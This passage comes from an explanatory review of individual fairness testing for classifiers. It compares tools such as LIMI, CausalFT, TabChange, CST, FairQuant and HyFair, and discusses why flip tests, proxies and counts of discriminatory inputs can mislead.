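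Quan and colleagues reduced the count further by penalising the network during training whenever flipping a record's protected attribute changed the output. GRFT then found 2,851 discriminatory inputs on average, and accuracy was 79.8%. This method also uses only the original records, so the case for generating thousands of discriminatory inputs to train on is weak.

The search tools are still useful for checking a repair. Quan and colleagues also compressed the networks trained on flipped records, as a developer might do to run them on a phone. On German Credit, GRFT then found roughly three to four times as many discriminatory inputs as before compression, so a developer should test both the compressed and uncompressed models.

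## Whether the flipped person could exist, 2022 to 2026

All the searches and most of the repairs described so far rely on the flip, and there are two main objections to it. First, changing only a protected attribute can produce a description of a person who could not exist. Second, a model can pass the test perfectly while using a stand-in for the protected attribute, such as the region where an applicant lives.

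### Female husbands and ten-year-old borrowers

The census data record a person's sex separately from whether the person is a husband or a wife. Flipping only the sex in a married man's record produces a female husband, and a different decision for that record may have little to do with sex. Suppose a lender's software rejects any form with contradictory answers. Every husband it approves would then fail the flip test, even if the lender treated married men and married women alike.

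The starting record can also be impossible even before the flip, because Aequitas draws each attribute value without regard to the others. *Latent Imitator* gives the example of a ten-year-old who gets a loan. Realistic starting records don't fix the flip, since flipping the sex in a husband's record still produces a female husband.

Kitamura, Amasaki and colleagues proposed making validity part of the test in *Toward Individual Fairness Testing with Data Validity* (2024). Their preliminary evaluation suggested that many of the discriminatory inputs found by leading tools may be invalid. Takashi Kitamura, who also worked on CGFT, KOSEI and AFT, has a grant to develop the idea until March 2028. The grant's entry in KAKENHI, Japan's database of public research grants, is titled *Fairness Testing with Data Plausibility* (2025) and describes plausibility as whether the data actually exist.

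### LIMI: searching among realistic records

LIMI, the tool from *Latent Imitator*, tries to make the starting records realistic. It uses a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which one neural network turns lists of random numbers into records and another tries to tell these from real ones. The lists are called latent vectors, and together they make up the latent space. LIMI searches this space instead of changing attributes directly:

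1. Train a GAN on the dataset, generate a million records and submit them to the tested model.
2. Keep the records for which the model is at least 70% confident, and sample them so that each decision has 50,000 examples.
3. Fit a flat boundary in the latent space between the vectors that lead to approval and those that lead to refusal.
4. Move each of the million latent vectors z straight onto the boundary.
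5. Turn the new vector, and two others a short distance to either side of it, back into records. Flip them one at a time until one turns out to be discriminatory.

Step 4 takes a single calculation,

z₀ = z − (w · z + b) w

where w is a vector of length 1 at right angles to the boundary and b sets the boundary's position. LIMI therefore needs no step-by-step search. The boundary is only an approximation, which is why step 5 also tries a point on each side. Without those extra points, LIMI found about half as many discriminatory inputs.

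The experiment scored each tool's finds for naturalness. The score compares the spread of values in each attribute, and the relationship between each pair of attributes, with those in the real data. A perfect match would score 100%. These are the results for neural networks. The numbers of finds come from searches of up to an hour, while the naturalness scores come from searches without a time limit:

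| Data and protected attribute | Naturalness, Aequitas | Naturalness, NeuronFair | Naturalness, LIMI | Finds, Aequitas | Finds, NeuronFair | Finds, LIMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, gender | 51% | 64% | 81% | 3,484 | 12,791 | 86,065 |
| Census, race | 48% | 67% | 82% | 3,393 | 11,991 | 132,018 |
| Census, age | 46% | 64% | 82% | 3,982 | 13,214 | 148,221 |
| Credit, gender | 68% | 74% | 80% | 1,671 | 4,469 | 164,569 |
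| Credit, age | 65% | 74% | 80% | 1,645 | 6,532 | 261,504 |
| Bank, age | 61% | 72% | 81% | 1,435 | 5,143 | 145,901 |
| Medical survey, gender | 69% | 71% | 83% | 1,549 | 3,970 | 109,701 |

LIMI found the most cases of discrimination, and its cases scored as the most natural in every experiment. But the naturalness score measures how closely a whole batch of records matches the real data, so a batch can score well even if some of its records describe people who could not exist. The score also covers only the generated records, not their flipped versions, which LIMI produces in the usual way.

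### CausalFT: a real record in every pair

CausalFT, the tool from *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing*, runs on top of an existing search tool such as ADF or SG. It uses cause and effect to guide the search, and real records to check the results:

1. Apply LiNGAM, an algorithm that infers causes from data, to draw a graph of how the attributes affect one another.
2. Among the attributes that the protected attribute affects directly, choose the one with the largest estimated effect. For age in the census data, this is marital status.
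3. Search as if both attributes were protected. The two versions of a person may differ in age, marital status or both, and the search perturbs only the other attributes.
4. Repair any pair that differs in marital status. Look in the test data for a record that differs from one member of the pair only in age and gets a different decision. If there is none, discard the pair.

In one example where gender was the protected attribute, the search found a separated man and a married woman who got different decisions. That pair doesn't show gender discrimination, because their marital status differs too. But the test data also contained a married man who matched the woman in everything except gender, and the model gave him a different decision from hers.

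Adding CausalFT improved the results in 1,209 of 1,296 comparisons across six search tools, four models, eight datasets and three measures of fairness. In one of the larger gains, the number of discriminatory inputs NeuronFair found rose from 3,020 to 3,440 out of 10,000 generated. Choosing the second attribute by its causal effect beat choosing it by correlation in 831 comparisons and made little difference in 432.

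The paper reports that about 24% of pairs were invalid, although its table gives an average of about 18%. CausalFT repaired about 81% of the invalid pairs. A pair counts as invalid if its two members differ in more than the protected attribute, so these figures don't show how many of the pairs found describe impossible people.

The better safeguard against impossible people is the rule that every final pair must include a record from the test data. But the other member is that record with its protected attribute changed, so a tester could find all these pairs by flipping the test records one by one, without any search. The published counts also seem inconsistent with the rule. German Credit has 300 test records, which allow at most 300 pairs if gender has two values, yet the table implies more than 3,000 valid pairs for gender.

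### TabChange: turning the husband into a wife

Even a real record can become impossible when its protected attribute is flipped. *TabChange* (Dahal, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by also changing related attributes, but only those that appear strongly linked to the protected one in the data. It measures each link by mutual information, which is zero if knowing one attribute reveals nothing about the other. If no link exceeds 0.1, *TabChange* flips only the protected attribute.

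Otherwise it trains an encoder, a network that compresses each record, and a decoder that rebuilds it. It also trains a third network to predict the person's sex from the compressed record, and trains the encoder to make that prediction impossible. Ideally, the compressed record then contains everything about the person except sex and whatever follows from it. The decoder can rebuild the record as a man's or a woman's, changing "husband" to "wife" where necessary.

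To judge the results, the researchers mined rules from each dataset, much as Patel and colleagues did for their constraints, and counted how many changed records obeyed them:

| Data and changed attribute | Strongest link | Method | Changed records that obey the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census, race | 0.10 | plain flip | 100% |
| Census, sex | 0.27 | encoder and decoder | 99.8% |
| COMPAS, race | 0.02 | plain flip | 100% |
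| COMPAS, sex | 0.01 | plain flip | 99.4% |
| Bank, age | 0.11 | encoder and decoder | 96.7% |
| German Credit, age | 0.04 | plain flip | 43% |

On COMPAS, then, the validity objection to the plain flip hardly matters. On German Credit, only 86 of the 200 flipped test records obeyed the rules, although age had no strong link to any single attribute. Some rules may involve several attributes at once, which a measure of pairs can't detect. With only 1,000 loans in the dataset, others may be coincidences, and a record that breaks a coincidental rule is unusual rather than impossible. (The paper also gives 45% for sex, but the figures in that row are identical to those for changing sex and age together, so it is probably a copying error.)

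A rival method, which always rebuilds the record, raised the share for age on German Credit from 43% to 79%. But its records were almost six times as far from the originals, and when so much else about a borrower changes, a different decision is not good evidence of age discrimination.

Dahal and Kacker's experiments measure how many flips of ordinary records pass a validity filter. They don't test any classifier for discrimination, and they don't show how many of the discriminatory inputs found by Aequitas or ADF would pass such a filter. That share could be much lower, because those tools also start from unrealistic records or create them.

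### The case for testing rare people

A validity filter can also hide discrimination. If a company's records contain no female executives, a rule mined from them may be that all executives are men. The filter would then discard the flips that show how the model would treat the first woman in that job. A deployed model has to make decisions about such people when they apply, and their rarity doesn't justify treating them inconsistently.

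*Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* similarly argues that constraints on how the protected attribute combines with others could themselves be discriminatory, so CausalFT imposes none. A rule based on the usual age of graduates, for example, would exclude a gifted student who finished university very young.

This argument is strong for people who are merely unusual but weak for people who could not exist. A model's output for a ten-year-old borrower harms nobody if the lender never accepts applications from children. Rules mined from data can't reliably distinguish the two cases, so reporting the doubtful results separately would be safer than deleting them.

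Testers also find discrimination when they start from real records. In the LIMI experiments, changing race altered a census network's decision for 16.3% of real records, compared with 7.1% of random inputs. For age, the figures were 26.9% and 10.7%. Some of the altered records may still have been impossible, but unrealistic starting points can't explain these results.

### A lender that never asks about group

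Realistic records don't help if the model relies on a stand-in for the protected attribute. Suppose the invented lender removes group from its form and gives the two extra points to applicants in regions 6 to 10. It now approves the loan when

income + savings + 2 × (1 if region is 6 or more, otherwise 0) ≥ 12

The rule no longer uses group, so none of the 2,000 inputs is discriminatory, and both groups have an approval rate of 54.5% over the full domain.

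Suppose that 90% of group 1 lives in regions 6 to 10 and 90% of group 0 in regions 1 to 5, and that both groups have the same spread of incomes and savings. The lender approves 62.1% of group 1 and 46.9% of group 0, a gap of 15.2 percentage points, although its rule passes the flip test perfectly. The original rule, which explicitly favoured group 1, produced a gap of 19 points.

In their survey, Chen and colleagues call leaving out the protected attribute "fairness through unawareness". They criticize both this practice and the flip test for neglecting correlations between the protected attribute and other attributes.

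CausalFT would miss the problem too. It might find a group 0 applicant in region 3 and a group 1 applicant in region 8 who get different decisions. But it would class the pair as invalid, and the repair would fail because changing the group alone never changes the decision.

If a tester suspected region, they could declare it a protected attribute. Flipping it would change the decision for 19 of the 100 pairs of income and savings. But this test would count any use of region as discrimination, even if the lender had a good reason for it.

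In *Fairness Invariants*, Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2026) demonstrate the same weakness with a small hiring program. Its only inputs are an applicant's college rank, where a lower number is better, and years of experience. It hires anyone whose rank is 5 or better, or whose experience minus rank is above −5. In the invented population, belonging to one ethnic group adds 5 to a person's college rank.

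An applicant from outside that group with a college rank of 16 and 12 years of experience is hired, because experience minus rank is −4. In the other group, the same person would have had a rank of 21 and a difference of −9, and the program would have rejected them. The researchers' tool, Remi, changes ethnicity and college rank together, and it found 2,250 such pairs among 30,000 applicants. Changing ethnicity alone would have found none. When Remi changes a husband's sex, it also changes "husband" to "wife" to avoid creating a female husband.

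### Counterfactual fairness

Remi's test follows counterfactual fairness, a definition by Kusner and colleagues in which the attributes that depend on the protected one change with it. A person must get the same decision in both versions. Let a be the person's protected value and x the other attributes. Let a′ be a different protected value and x′ what the other attributes would then have been. In the notation of Chen and colleagues, the classifier Ŷ is fair if, for every outcome y,

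P(Ŷ(x, a) = y | x, a) = P(Ŷ(x′, a′) = y | x, a)

The plain flip is the special case in which x′ equals x. In all other cases the tester needs a structural causal model, a set of equations that state how each attribute depends on its causes. Each equation also has a noise term for whatever else affects that person. The calculation has three steps:

1. Work out which noise values fit the person's actual record.
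2. Change the protected attribute.
3. Recalculate the other attributes from the equations, keeping the same noise values.

*Counterfactual Situation Testing* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2023) applies this to an invented bank with 5,000 loan applicants. The bank never sees gender and approves a loan when salary plus five times the account balance exceeds $225,000. In the causal model, being a woman lowers salary by $15,000 on average and also lowers the balance.

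In one example, the model turns a woman with a salary of $35,000 and a balance of $7,048 into a man with $50,796 and $13,852. By the bank's formula, the woman's total is $70,240 and the man's is $120,056. The bank would refuse both, so it passes the test for this applicant. But overall, 22% of the women were refused a loan they would have got as men.

### Comparing groups of similar people

A single comparison may be a fluke, and courts often want to see a pattern. Situation testing, an older method, looks for such a pattern in past decisions. For each woman who might have a complaint, it finds the k women and k men whose records are most like hers and compares how often the bank refused each group.

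Alvarez and Ruggieri change one part of this. Their counterfactual situation testing, or CST, still compares the woman with women like her, but it chooses the men who are most like her male counterfactual. These are the results for the bank with k set to 15:

| Test | What it compares | Women it flags |
|---|---|---|
| Plain flip | the woman and the same record with gender changed | 0% |
| Situation testing | women like her and men like her | 3.2% |
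| Counterfactual fairness | the woman and her male counterfactual | 22% |
| CST | women like her and men like her counterfactual | 16.8% |
| CST, including the woman and her counterfactual | the same groups, with one more member each | 24.5% |

The bank uses only salary and balance, so ordinary situation testing can find a difference only when the men it picks are not exact matches. CST finds many more cases because it compares women with richer men, on the view that the women would have been richer if they had been men.

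CST can also flag a woman who would have got the same decision as a man. In one case, the bank refused half of the women like her and none of the men like her counterfactual, which suggests that she was a borderline applicant in a group that is often disadvantaged. But the percentages in the table count any difference above zero. CST flagged another woman because the bank refused one of 16 women and none of 16 men, a difference that chance could easily explain.

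CST draws its comparison groups from people in the bank's records, so it largely avoids the problem of impossible people. But it needs a dataset of past decisions, so it can't search for new cases as Aequitas does.

### Which causal model to believe

A counterfactual test is only as reliable as its equations. Alvarez and Ruggieri say the people involved must agree on a "worldview" before the test begins. They also assume that no hidden factor influences two of the attributes at once, which they concede is difficult to check.

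A group 0 applicant to the blind lender has income 6, savings 4 and region 3. Suppose past segregation decided where each group lives, and the applicant would have lived in region 8 as a member of group 1. The total would then be 12 instead of 10, so the lender's rule denies this person a loan they would have received as a member of group 1. Suppose instead that a family's place of origin determines both its group and its region. Changing only the group would then leave the applicant in region 3, and the lender would pass the test. Records of who lives where could fit either account.

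Algorithms that infer causes from data don't settle such questions. In the graph that CausalFT derived from the census data, age affects gender through marital status, though marital status doesn't affect gender. Such an error does limited harm in CausalFT, which uses the graph only to guide its search and checks every case it finds with a plain flip, but it would change the result of a counterfactual test.

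Flipping only the protected attribute also assumes a causal model, one in which that attribute affects nothing else. Alvarez and Ruggieri draw on the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann, who argues that comparing a woman with a man who is identical in every other respect ignores how gender shaped those other respects. The plain flip does have the advantage that its assumption is easy to see.

### Letting other attributes change without a causal model

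Some tools let other attributes change without modelling which attributes affect which. LIMI does this for photographs, where editing one value can't change a person's gender. It moves an image's latent vector to the opposite side of a boundary between male and female faces, which can change other features. In an hour, about 5,000 of 50,000 tests on a smile detector produced different outputs. But if the GAN that generates the images learned from photographs in which women smile more often, the female version may really be smiling, and a different output would be correct.

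RULER, a 2022 tool, allows small changes in the non-protected attributes alongside the flip. The cases it finds are weaker evidence of discrimination because any model with a sharp cutoff will produce them. Suppose the invented lender ignores both group and region, and approves a loan whenever income and savings add up to at least 12. It refuses a group 0 applicant with a total of 11 and approves a group 1 applicant with a total of 12. If the search may flip the group and also change one other attribute by a single step, 190 of the 1,000 combinations count as discriminatory, the same number as flipping only the group finds when the lender gives group 1 its two-point bonus.

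These cases do show that the lender treats similar people differently, which violates the condition that Dwork and colleagues proposed. A tester could check whether group affects the decision by making the same small change without flipping the group. This lender's decision would still change every time, so group does not affect it.

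## What a count of discriminatory inputs measures

The number of discriminatory inputs a tool finds is a poor measure of how much the model discriminates, even if every input describes a plausible person. Researchers mostly rank these tools by how many different discriminatory inputs they find, their hit rate and their speed, and sometimes by how varied the inputs are. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* defines the goal as finding as many unique discriminatory inputs as possible.

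### Hit rate and prevalence

The fully-directed version of Aequitas had a hit rate of 70.32% on Fair SVM, although Udeshi and colleagues estimated that only about 3.9% of the input domain is discriminatory. The hit rate exceeds this prevalence because the search stays near discriminatory inputs it has already found. Ranking models by hit rate can therefore put them in the wrong order for prevalence. The random forest's hit rate was 35%, half that of Fair SVM, but its prevalence was 8.8%, more than twice as high. The hit rate estimates the prevalence only if the tool draws its inputs uniformly at random.

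The number of discriminatory inputs a tool finds is also a poor guide to how common they are. When Zhao and colleagues tested tree ensembles, ExpGA found 2.7 times as many discriminatory inputs in the law student model as in the Bank Marketing model, although their exact prevalence was about 90 times as high in the Bank Marketing model.

Prevalence also has a weakness, because it depends on which inputs the domain includes. Suppose the invented lender's form accepted incomes up to 100 instead of 10. The number of combinations of income, savings and region would rise from 1,000 to 10,000, but the same 190 would be discriminatory. The prevalence would fall from 19% to 1.9% without any change to the lender's rule.

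### One applicant in ten regions

The lender ignores region, so an input with income 6 and savings 4 is discriminatory in all ten regions. A tool that finds one of these inputs can produce the other nine by changing only the region, with a hit rate of 100%. Removing duplicates doesn't reduce the count, because the ten inputs are all different.

A search that rewards success, such as fully-directed Aequitas, drifts towards such changes, and ADF favours them by design.

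The count also depends on how inputs are counted and how many discriminatory seeds are supplied. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* counts both members of a pair, so two pairs make four discriminatory inputs. *Enhanced Fairness Testing via Generating Effective Initial Individual Discriminatory Instances* reports that the number of discriminatory inputs found grows linearly with the number of discriminatory seeds, so a researcher can raise the count for the same model by supplying more such seeds.

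### Measuring variety

Suppose one tool reports the applicant with income 6 and savings 4 in all ten regions. Another reports ten applicants with incomes from 1 to 10, each in a different region, whose income and savings always add up to 11. The number of finds is the same, but measures of diversity can tell the lists apart:

| Measure | Same applicant in ten regions | Ten different applicants |
|---|---|---|
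| Discriminatory inputs | 10 | 10 |
| Different pairs of income and savings | 1 | 10 |
| Different pairs of values, over all attributes | 21 | 30 |
| Groups with similar SHAP values | 1 | up to 10 |

The third row is pairwise coverage, which VBT-CT uses to spread out its test cases. It measures how widely a list covers the input domain, whether or not the model uses the attributes. The first list still scores 21 because each region forms one pair with income 6 and another with savings 4.

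The last row groups the inputs by their SHAP values, as I&D does with its seeds. Region contributes nothing to the lender's decisions, so the first list forms a single group. This measure comes closer to counting different causes of discrimination, but it depends on how finely the tester divides the groups.

A list of discriminatory inputs that covered rare and common combinations of attribute values evenly would have good coverage but a low naturalness score as measured in *Latent Imitator*.

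A large lead in efficiency needn't bring an equal lead in variety, as AFT's modest gain in diversity over ExpGA shows. 神吉, 岡野 and colleagues (2024), in *差別データ多様性を意識した敵対的標本に基づく公平性テスト算法*, built diversity into an existing search method for neural networks, and report that it then found a wider range of discriminatory data. (The title describes a diversity-aware fairness testing algorithm based on adversarial examples.)

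### When a search finds nothing

If none of n randomly drawn inputs is discriminatory, the proportion of discriminatory inputs in the domain is probably below about 3/n, but a large domain could still contain many. The largest domain in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* has 4.13 × 10¹⁵ inputs, so even if a million draws turned up no discriminatory inputs, it could still contain about 12 billion.

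This limit applies only to random draws, because a directed search concentrates on some parts of the domain and its tests aren't a representative sample. AFT and SG each searched the law student model for an hour and found no discriminatory inputs, but about 3,300 random draws would have had a 95% chance of finding one. A tester whose directed search finds nothing should also draw a random sample.

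### Proving that no pair exists

Verification can go further, because a verifier analyses whole regions of the domain instead of single inputs. *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers* (Calzavara, Cazzaro et al., 2022) does this for decision trees and ensembles of them. The method computes a set of boxes that together contain every discriminatory input, and possibly some harmless ones, so the model cannot discriminate on any input outside them.

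The method then looks for readable conditions that describe such regions, starting with the shortest. For the lender, "income at most 4 and savings at most 5" is one, because the sum can't exceed 9. "Income at least 6 and savings at least 6" is another. Together they cover 45 of the 81 pairs of income and savings for which group makes no difference. Stopping the method early leaves some fair regions undescribed but produces no false guarantees.

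Kim, Wang and Wang (2024), in *FairQuant*, applied verification to neural networks with up to 10,000 neurons. With gender as the protected attribute, their tool works like this:

1. Take a region of the domain, and calculate a range that contains every output the network could give to the men in it. Do the same for the women.
2. If both ranges lead to the same decision, certify the whole region as fair. If they lead to opposite decisions, mark the whole region as discriminatory.
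3. Otherwise, split the region in two and return to step 1 with each half.
4. Once a region is the result of 15 splits, also sample it for a discriminatory pair. If one turns up, leave the region undecided. After 20 splits, leave it undecided in any case.

The results for three of the 32 networks show how little the length of a list reveals:

| Data and protected attribute | Neurons | Discriminatory inputs found | Proved fair | Proved discriminatory | Undecided |
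|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 10,000 | 15 | 97.59% | 2.40% | 0% |
| Bank, age | 80 | 2,820 | 94.23% | 0% | 5.76% |
| Census, gender | 128 | 71,012 | 19.12% | 0% | 80.87% |

The COMPAS network has the fewest examples, but it is the only network with a complete analysis. Each of its 15 examples represents a region that makes up 0.16% of the domain and is discriminatory throughout. In the census network, each example is a single input from an undecided region, so the prevalence of discriminatory inputs could be anywhere from almost zero to 81%. The COMPAS data have only six attributes, which probably more than made up for the difficulty added by the network's size.

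FairQuant found discriminatory inputs in all 32 networks, and no run took longer than about eight minutes. Fairify, the earlier verifier, found them in only 20, with a 30-minute limit. Its failures on the other 12 were not evidence of fairness, because a verifier that runs out of time or memory hasn't proved anything.

### Counting clusters of outcomes

*Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) presents HyFair, a tool that combines proof with random search and also measures how severe each case is. HyFair takes the versions of a person that differ only in protected attributes, sorts their scores into 20 bands, each 0.05 wide, and counts the bands that contain at least one score. This count is the number of clusters, k, which is close to the number of groups in DICE's measure.

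HyFair alternates between a solver and simulated annealing. It first gives the solver two copies of the network, as in PyFair, to find the largest possible difference between their scores. If that difference is at most 0.05, the network is fair by HyFair's definition. Otherwise, HyFair uses the solver's answer as a seed for simulated annealing, a random search that accepts any candidate with more clusters and occasionally one with fewer. When the search stops improving, the solver supplies a new seed.

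Akash and colleagues tested 20 networks trained on the census and Bank Marketing data. On 17 of them, HyFair's solver found more discriminatory inputs than Fairify did. In four-hour searches, simulated annealing reached 16 to 20 clusters on the census networks and 6 to 9 on the bank networks. The worst cases were often rare. On one census network, simulated annealing found 2,245 discriminatory inputs on average, but only about four of them had the maximum of 19 clusters.

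Two searches can find similar numbers of discriminatory inputs but differ in how severe the discrimination is. On one bank network, a plain random walk found 2,450 discriminatory inputs and simulated annealing found 2,315, but the random walk reached at most seven clusters and simulated annealing reached eight.

The same problem affects repairs. Akash and colleagues retrained another bank network on its discriminatory inputs, and a new search found 264 such inputs, down from 1,608. But the largest number of clusters rose from six to nine, so the worst case was more severe. They also tried rules that make the original model withhold a decision where large numbers of clusters are likely. On a third bank network, these rules reduced the number of discriminatory inputs found from about 5,400 to 22, though the applicants affected would need a decision from somebody else.

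HyFair's certificates of fairness are less convincing. Akash and colleagues treat two bank networks as certified, but in their own comparison Fairify found discriminatory inputs in both. In one of the networks, the first such input had four clusters on average. Scores that fall into four clusters must span more than 0.1, twice the permitted difference. The solver had a limit of 100 seconds, so it may have run out of time. Akash and colleagues acknowledge that the time limit and the choice of seeds restrict what their certificates guarantee.

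### Comparing counts across papers

FairQuant found 5,135 and 7,017 discriminatory inputs in the same two bank networks, but those counts alone would not contradict HyFair, because FairQuant counts any change of decision, while HyFair requires the scores to differ by more than 0.05. A flip that moves a score from 0.49 to 0.51 is discriminatory only under FairQuant's rule.

Even the same tool, dataset and protected attribute can produce very different counts. Five papers report results for Aequitas on neural networks trained on the census data, with gender as the protected attribute:

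| Tool that the paper introduced | Limit on the search | Discriminatory inputs found by Aequitas |
|---|---|---|
| ADF | number of samples | 2,930 |
| NeuronFair | number of starting points and steps | 1,995 |
| ExpGA | one hour | 1,797 |
| LIMI | up to one hour | 3,484 |
| DICE | 15 minutes | 10,400 |

In 15 minutes, Aequitas found almost six times as many discriminatory inputs in the DICE experiment as in an hour in the ExpGA experiment. Differences in the networks, the computers and the code could all have contributed. A tool that finds 20,000 discriminatory inputs in one paper therefore isn't necessarily better than one that finds 10,000 in another.

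Studies also code protected attributes differently. Kim and colleagues divide age into two groups, while other researchers allow many ages. More values give each input more chances to count as discriminatory. Because most of the searches are random, each run gives a different result, as Perez Morales and colleagues complained. A small lead in a single run may therefore be due to chance, even when both tools test the same model with the same budget.

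### The 2026 critique

Barcomb, Licorish and colleagues (2026), in *How Fair is Software Fairness Testing?*, argue more broadly that testers rely on narrow, mostly Western datasets, treat one idea of fairness as universal and reduce it to a single metric. This position paper reports no experiments, and many of its examples concern language, speech or image models, but several of its points still apply to the search tools.

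The evidence supports the complaint about datasets, since most of the experiments use a handful of American, German and Portuguese ones. Generated inputs only partly make up for this, because a search can produce new combinations of values but can't add a category missing from the data. Kim and colleagues, for instance, reduced race in the COMPAS data to white and non-white, so no flip test on those networks could detect a difference in how they treat two non-white groups.

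Another objection, from Barcomb and colleagues, is that fairness tests often use the majority group's results as the standard for everyone else. This fits the flip test less well. The Chicago toolkit's ratios require a reference group, but the flip test has none because it compares versions of the same person with one another and counts a difference in either direction.

They also warn that testing one attribute at a time misses what happens to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups. Flipping several protected attributes together, as Patel and colleagues did, can reveal such cases, so the weakness lies in how researchers often use the test. Recent work still has this weakness. Akash and colleagues, for example, say HyFair doesn't handle combinations of protected attributes.

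The complaint about fixed definitions is harder to answer because the flip test can't exempt a deliberate correction for past disadvantage, even if a tester chooses the protected attributes and the threshold to suit local concerns. Barcomb and colleagues want the people affected to help decide what counts as unfair in a test. They also want communities to be able to refuse algorithmic decisions altogether, and a model's consistency under flips is irrelevant to that choice.
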